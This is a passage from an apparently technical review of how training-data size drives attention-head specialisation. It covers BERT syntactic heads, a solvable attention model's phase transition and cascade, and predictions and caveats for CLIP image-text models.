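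The medium scale takes little compute, but its best model in the main results reaches only 29.7% on ImageNet, and that model's heads may not have developed clear roles. The large scale reaches 63.1% with a ViT-B/16, close to the accuracy of OpenAI's smaller models. Thirty runs at that scale would take less compute than training one ViT-L/14. Researchers could use them to compare random subsets of different sizes, or filters that keep equal numbers of pairs, with enough repeats to measure the variation between runs.

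## Why more data could make heads specialise

Catteau and colleagues studied how the amount of training data affects attention heads in BERT, a language model. They also analysed a simplified attention layer for which they could calculate how much data the heads need to specialise. Neither analysis involves captioned images, so the results give a reason to expect an effect of data in CLIP but don't measure one.

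### Syntactic heads in small BERT models

As BERT learns to fill in missing words in a text, some of its heads start to link grammatically related words, such as an article and its noun. Catteau and colleagues asked how many training sequences a model needs before such heads appear.

They trained a small BERT with 4 layers of 8 heads from scratch on datasets of between 1,000 and 60,000 sequences, mostly in steps of 3,000. Each sequence had 128 tokens (words or parts of words) from books and the English Wikipedia, and the larger datasets contained the smaller ones. BERT training often hides different words on each pass, which effectively creates new examples, so they kept the hidden words fixed. Every run had 10,000 steps of 256 sequences, which is 2,560 passes over the smallest dataset and about 43 over the largest. They repeated each size with five random seeds.

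To measure specialisation, they used 1,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* in which linguists had marked each word's grammatical parent. In "the dog chased a cat", the parent of "the" is "dog", and the parent of "dog" is "chased". A head finds a word's parent if the parent is the other word with the strongest attention link to it. The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of parents that the best head finds:

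$$\text{UAS} = \max_{h,l,d}\ \frac{\text{number of parents found by head } h \text{ of layer } l \text{ in direction } d}{\text{number of words with a parent}}$$

The direction d matters because a head may attend from a word to its parent or from the parent to the word. Suppose the strongest links in the example go from "the" to "dog", from "dog" to "chased", from "a" to "cat" and from "cat" to "a". Three of these four links go from a word to its parent, so the head scores 0.75. With 32 heads and two directions, the score is the highest of 64 results.

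The score rose sharply over a limited range of dataset sizes, and the error on hidden words changed abruptly in the same range. Results also varied more between seeds near this rise.

The main comparison may be flawed because Catteau and colleagues scored each model at the checkpoint with the lowest validation error. Models trained on little data soon start to overfit, so this checkpoint can come earlier in their training. To see whether longer training would help, the team tracked the score through 15,000-step runs on 5,000, 20,000 and 60,000 sequences. Syntactic heads emerged only when the dataset was large enough, so short training doesn't explain why the small-data models lacked them, though repetition of the training data could still play a part.

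The heads also emerged at four learning rates that differed by up to a factor of eight. The learning rate can shift the dataset size at which they appear, because it affects which checkpoint has the lowest error.

The main limitation of UAS for the question about CLIP is that it uses only the best head. It can show that at least one head has learned to track syntax, but the score could stay the same if ten more heads learned to do so. It also measures only where a head attends, not what it passes on.

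### One informative token among noise

To explain the sharp rise, Catteau and colleagues analysed a task simple enough to solve mathematically. The model has to find one informative token in a sequence of noise:

1. Choose F hidden directions, $k_1^*$ to $k_F^*$, in a space of D dimensions. These are the features, and they stay the same for the whole dataset.
2. For each sequence, pick one of L positions at random and draw a weight $\theta_f$ for each feature.
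3. Fill all L tokens with random noise, and add the weighted sum of the features to the token at the chosen position.
4. Give the sequence to a layer of H attention heads. Each head has one learned vector, $k_h$, and attends most to the tokens that align with it.
5. Average the outputs of the heads, and train their vectors so that the result comes as close as possible to the informative token.

A feature's strength, $\nu_f$, is the average of $\theta_f^2$, so a strong feature changes the informative token more than a weak one does. The overlap between head h and feature f is

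$$m_{hf} = \frac{k_h \cdot k_f^*}{D}$$

An overlap of zero means the head has learned nothing about the feature. A positive overlap makes the head attend to tokens with a positive amount of the feature, and a negative overlap does the opposite.

A small example shows why having different heads can help. Suppose there are ten tokens, two heads and one feature, whose weight is +2 in half of the sequences and −2 in the rest. The table ignores noise in the attention scores. The error is half the sum of squared differences between the actual attention weights and the ideal ones, which put all the attention on the informative token.

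| Overlaps of the two heads | Attention to the informative token, weight +2 | Attention, weight −2 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| +1 and +1 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| +1 and −1 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.33 |

Identical heads do well on half of the sequences and almost completely miss the informative token in the other half. Opposite heads give that token the same average attention but avoid the large misses, which the squared error penalises heavily.

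### The transition and the cascade

The key quantity is the number of training sequences per dimension, α = N/D (unrelated to the attention weights α used earlier). Catteau and colleagues let N and D grow with α fixed. In this limit, they calculated which head vectors minimise the training error plus a penalty on large weights, where λ sets the size of the penalty.

In one version of the task, the first feature always has the same weight and the second flips its sign at random. With little data, both heads learn the constant feature and remain identical. Above a critical value of α, they develop opposite overlaps with the flipping feature, and the error on new sequences falls faster. The overlaps grow continuously from zero, so the transition is a sudden change of slope rather than a jump.

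The change of slope is perfectly sharp only for infinitely large D. In simulations with 2,000 dimensions and ten random seeds, the trained heads closely followed the predicted curves. BERT is also finite, and Catteau and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment on it can't prove a true phase transition.

If λ is small, heads can fit chance patterns in the training sample before they learn the flipping feature. Their vectors then move apart in directions unrelated to any feature.

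| Phase | Overlap with the constant feature | Overlap with the flipping feature | Distance between the heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical heads | Same for both | Zero | Zero |
| Different but unspecialised | Same for both | Zero | Above zero |
| Specialised | Same for both | Opposite signs | Above zero |

The middle phase delays specialisation, so the model needs more data. A very large λ also increases the amount of data needed, because a feature must reduce the error more to justify larger weights. The critical amount of data therefore depends on the training recipe as well as on the data.

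When features differ in strength, the heads learn them from strongest to weakest, each at its own critical α. Catteau and colleagues showed this with two features of strengths 5 and 4, using four heads and sequences of five tokens. They also calculated that the best possible method can detect a feature of strength ν when $\alpha\nu^2 > 1$. In 4,000 dimensions, the threshold is 160 sequences for the stronger feature (α = 0.04) and 250 for the weaker one (α = 0.0625), and the attention layer needs more sequences than the best possible method does.

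In a second experiment, Catteau and colleagues found a similar cascade outside the solvable model. They trained transformers to predict the next token in artificial sequences, where that token depended on three groups of earlier positions of decreasing importance. Models trained on larger datasets used more of the groups.

The BERT results support the cascade less well. The scores for the four most frequent grammatical relations all rose at about the same dataset size, which suggests the model learned them together. A cascade is still possible, since rarer relations might need more data, but the experiment gives no example of a weaker feature that appears later.

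### A worked setting

Catteau and colleagues tested one setting for which the critical amount of data can be calculated by hand. It has one feature with a strength of 8 and an average weight of zero, two heads, five tokens per sequence, 5,000 dimensions and λ = 3. The critical α depends on C, which measures how steeply the error curves downwards when the heads start to move apart along the feature. When λ is large,

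$$\alpha_c \approx \frac{\lambda}{C}, \qquad C = \frac{\nu\,(L-1)(L-2)}{H L^3}$$

The formula for C follows from the analysis in *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026). Here it gives C = 8 × 4 × 3 / (2 × 125) = 0.384, so $\alpha_c$ is about 7.8. With 5,000 dimensions, the heads should start to specialise at about 39,000 sequences. Catteau and colleagues report that C predicts the transition well in their simulations, even though λ is only 3.

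The first row of the next table shows their setting. The other rows apply the same formula to settings they did not test.

| Setting | C | Critical α | Sequences needed | Of these, sequences with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.384 | 7.8 | 39,000 | 39,000 |
| Half the strength | 0.192 | 15.6 | 78,000 | 78,000 |
| Ten tokens instead of five | 0.288 | 10.4 | 52,000 | 52,000 |
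| Feature in only a tenth of sequences | 0.038 | 78 | 390,000 | 39,000 |

Halving the strength doubles the data needed. A rare feature also needs more data, just as a faint one does, because C depends on the average of $\theta^2$ over all sequences, including those where the weight is zero. If a feature appears in a tenth of the sequences, the dataset has to be ten times as large, but the number of sequences that contain the feature stays the same.

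### How heads specialise during training

Sagitova and colleagues had earlier studied how a model learns the same task over the course of training. Each training step used new sequences, so the model never saw an example twice.

They found that training has two stages. First, all heads move together towards the average of the signal, which takes the same amount of training time whatever the size of D. The heads then stay alike until small random differences between them grow large enough to separate them, which takes time proportional to log D. In a simulation with 10,000 dimensions and two equally strong features, the heads began to learn the constant feature at time 1 but separated along the flipping feature only at about time 10. With more features of unequal strength, the heads learned the strongest first.

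The heads in these simulations rarely tracked a single feature. With an ordinary softmax, the function that turns a head's scores into attention weights, each head learned a combination of features. Three features have eight possible combinations of signs, and in a simulation with eight heads, the heads spread across these combinations.

Sagitova and colleagues saw the same mixing with real images of handwritten digits. The model had to find the patch with a digit among patches of noise. With ordinary softmax, each of its ten heads learned a blend of digits. With Bayes-softmax, which normalises attention across all heads together, the heads learned clearly distinct digits. Bayes-softmax allows a head to contribute almost nothing when its feature is absent, whereas an ordinary head has to distribute its full attention even if every token is irrelevant.

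The theory uses a weaker definition of specialisation than concept-tracking heads imply. In the solvable model, heads count as specialised if their overlaps with the features differ. Each head can still respond to several features, so passing the threshold would not necessarily produce heads for colour alone or letters alone. CLIP uses ordinary softmax, although its heads also have value-output matrices, which could separate features that the attention weights mix.

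### Too little data or too little training

A head may fail to specialise for a statistical reason, because the dataset holds so little information that unspecialised heads fit it best. It may also fail for a dynamical reason, because specialised heads would fit the data better but training hasn't produced them yet.

The two are hard to tell apart when every training step uses new examples. Catteau and colleagues separate them by fixing the dataset and calculating the best solution for it, whatever path training takes. They then compare the critical amount of data with the time at which heads specialise when the data never repeat. For the first feature learned, in the limit of large D, large λ and very small starting weights,

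$$\frac{\alpha_c}{\lambda} = \frac{\tau_{\text{spec}}}{\log(\sqrt{D}/\eta)} = \frac{1}{C}$$

Here $\tau_{\text{spec}}$ is the training time at which the heads specialise, and η sets the size of the starting weights. In the worked setting, η is 0.001 and $\tau_{\text{spec}}$ is about 29. Halving the feature's strength would double both $\tau_{\text{spec}}$ and the critical amount of data.

The same property of the error therefore controls both delays, so a sudden change during training may reflect a statistical threshold. But the equation is exact only in an extreme limit. Catteau and colleagues expect the mechanism to hold in more realistic cases, though with different numbers, and they accept that some abrupt changes may be caused purely by training dynamics.

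The distinction suggests a test for CLIP. Cherti and colleagues trained a ViT-L/14 on 80 million image-text pairs for 38, 163 and 425 passes. If heads for some concept are missing after 38 passes but present after 425, the delay came from the training dynamics. If they are still missing after 425 passes but present in the model trained for just as long on 2.3 billion pairs, the smaller dataset is the likelier cause.

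### Predictions for image-text models

If heads need a roughly fixed number of examples of a concept, extra data should matter only for concepts that would otherwise have too few, such as rare or faint ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the number is 100,000. A dataset of 400 million pairs would then have enough examples of any concept that appears in at least one pair in 4,000, and LAION-2B would have enough of any that appears in at least one in 23,200. Both would have enough examples of common properties such as colour.

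Counting colour heads might therefore show no difference between the two datasets, even if only the larger one produced heads for rarer concepts. The prediction is easier to test with concepts of known frequency, by checking whether heads for the rarest ones appear only in models trained on the larger dataset. Changing the mix of data, as OpenAI did by capping the number of pairs per search query, could have the same effect as adding pairs.

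The theory also shows that different attention patterns don't prove specialisation, since heads can differ because they have fitted accidental patterns in the training sample. Such differences could explain some of the variation in the caption experiment by Vasu and colleagues, in which the heads of some models differed more in how far across the image they attended. They are probably small in models trained on more than a billion pairs, but attention distances alone can't rule them out. Training two models on separate random halves of a dataset would be a better test. Roles based on real features should appear in both models, unlike accidental differences.

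### Where the assumptions fail

The solvable model has a single layer, and its features are already present in the input. A head in a late layer of CLIP reads tokens that more than 20 earlier layers may have processed, and the feature it tracks may not exist until those layers have learned to compute it. Such heads could therefore appear late because the earlier layers needed more data or training.

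The heads in the solvable model also differ only in where they attend. They all pass on tokens unchanged, and the model averages their outputs without a residual stream. CLIP heads can specialise in what they output as well, and studies of concept-tracking heads mostly describe this output.

The training signal is also different. In the solvable model, the correct answer is always the informative token itself. CLIP's loss is contrastive, so a feature helps only if it distinguishes an image's caption from the others in the batch. A property visible in almost every photograph could still be of little use if captions never mention it. The "strength" of a concept in CLIP would therefore have to combine how often it appears, how visible it is and how much it helps to match captions. Nobody has derived such a measure, so the critical number of image-text pairs for a given concept can't be calculated.

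It is also unclear what should replace D in a real network. For the largest BERT dataset, dividing 60,000 sequences by the model's width of 512 gives an α of 117, but dividing by its millions of weights gives a value far below 1. Catteau and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with models of different sizes to find the right scale.

The calculations for a fixed dataset assume that training finds the best solution for that dataset. Cherti and colleagues trained ViT-L/14 for only 1.3 to 15 passes over 2.3 billion pairs, which is closer to training on new examples at every step. Dynamical delays may therefore matter more in such runs than in the BERT experiment.

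Finally, the exact thresholds rely on an assumption called replica symmetry, which is that if many copies of the model are fitted to the same data, every pair of copies is equally similar. Mathematicians have proved this for problems whose error surface has a single valley, but an attention layer's error surface can have several. Catteau and colleagues found that simulations agreed with the predictions in the settings they tested, but they warn that the assumption needs most scrutiny when λ is small, which is also where heads differ without having specialised.
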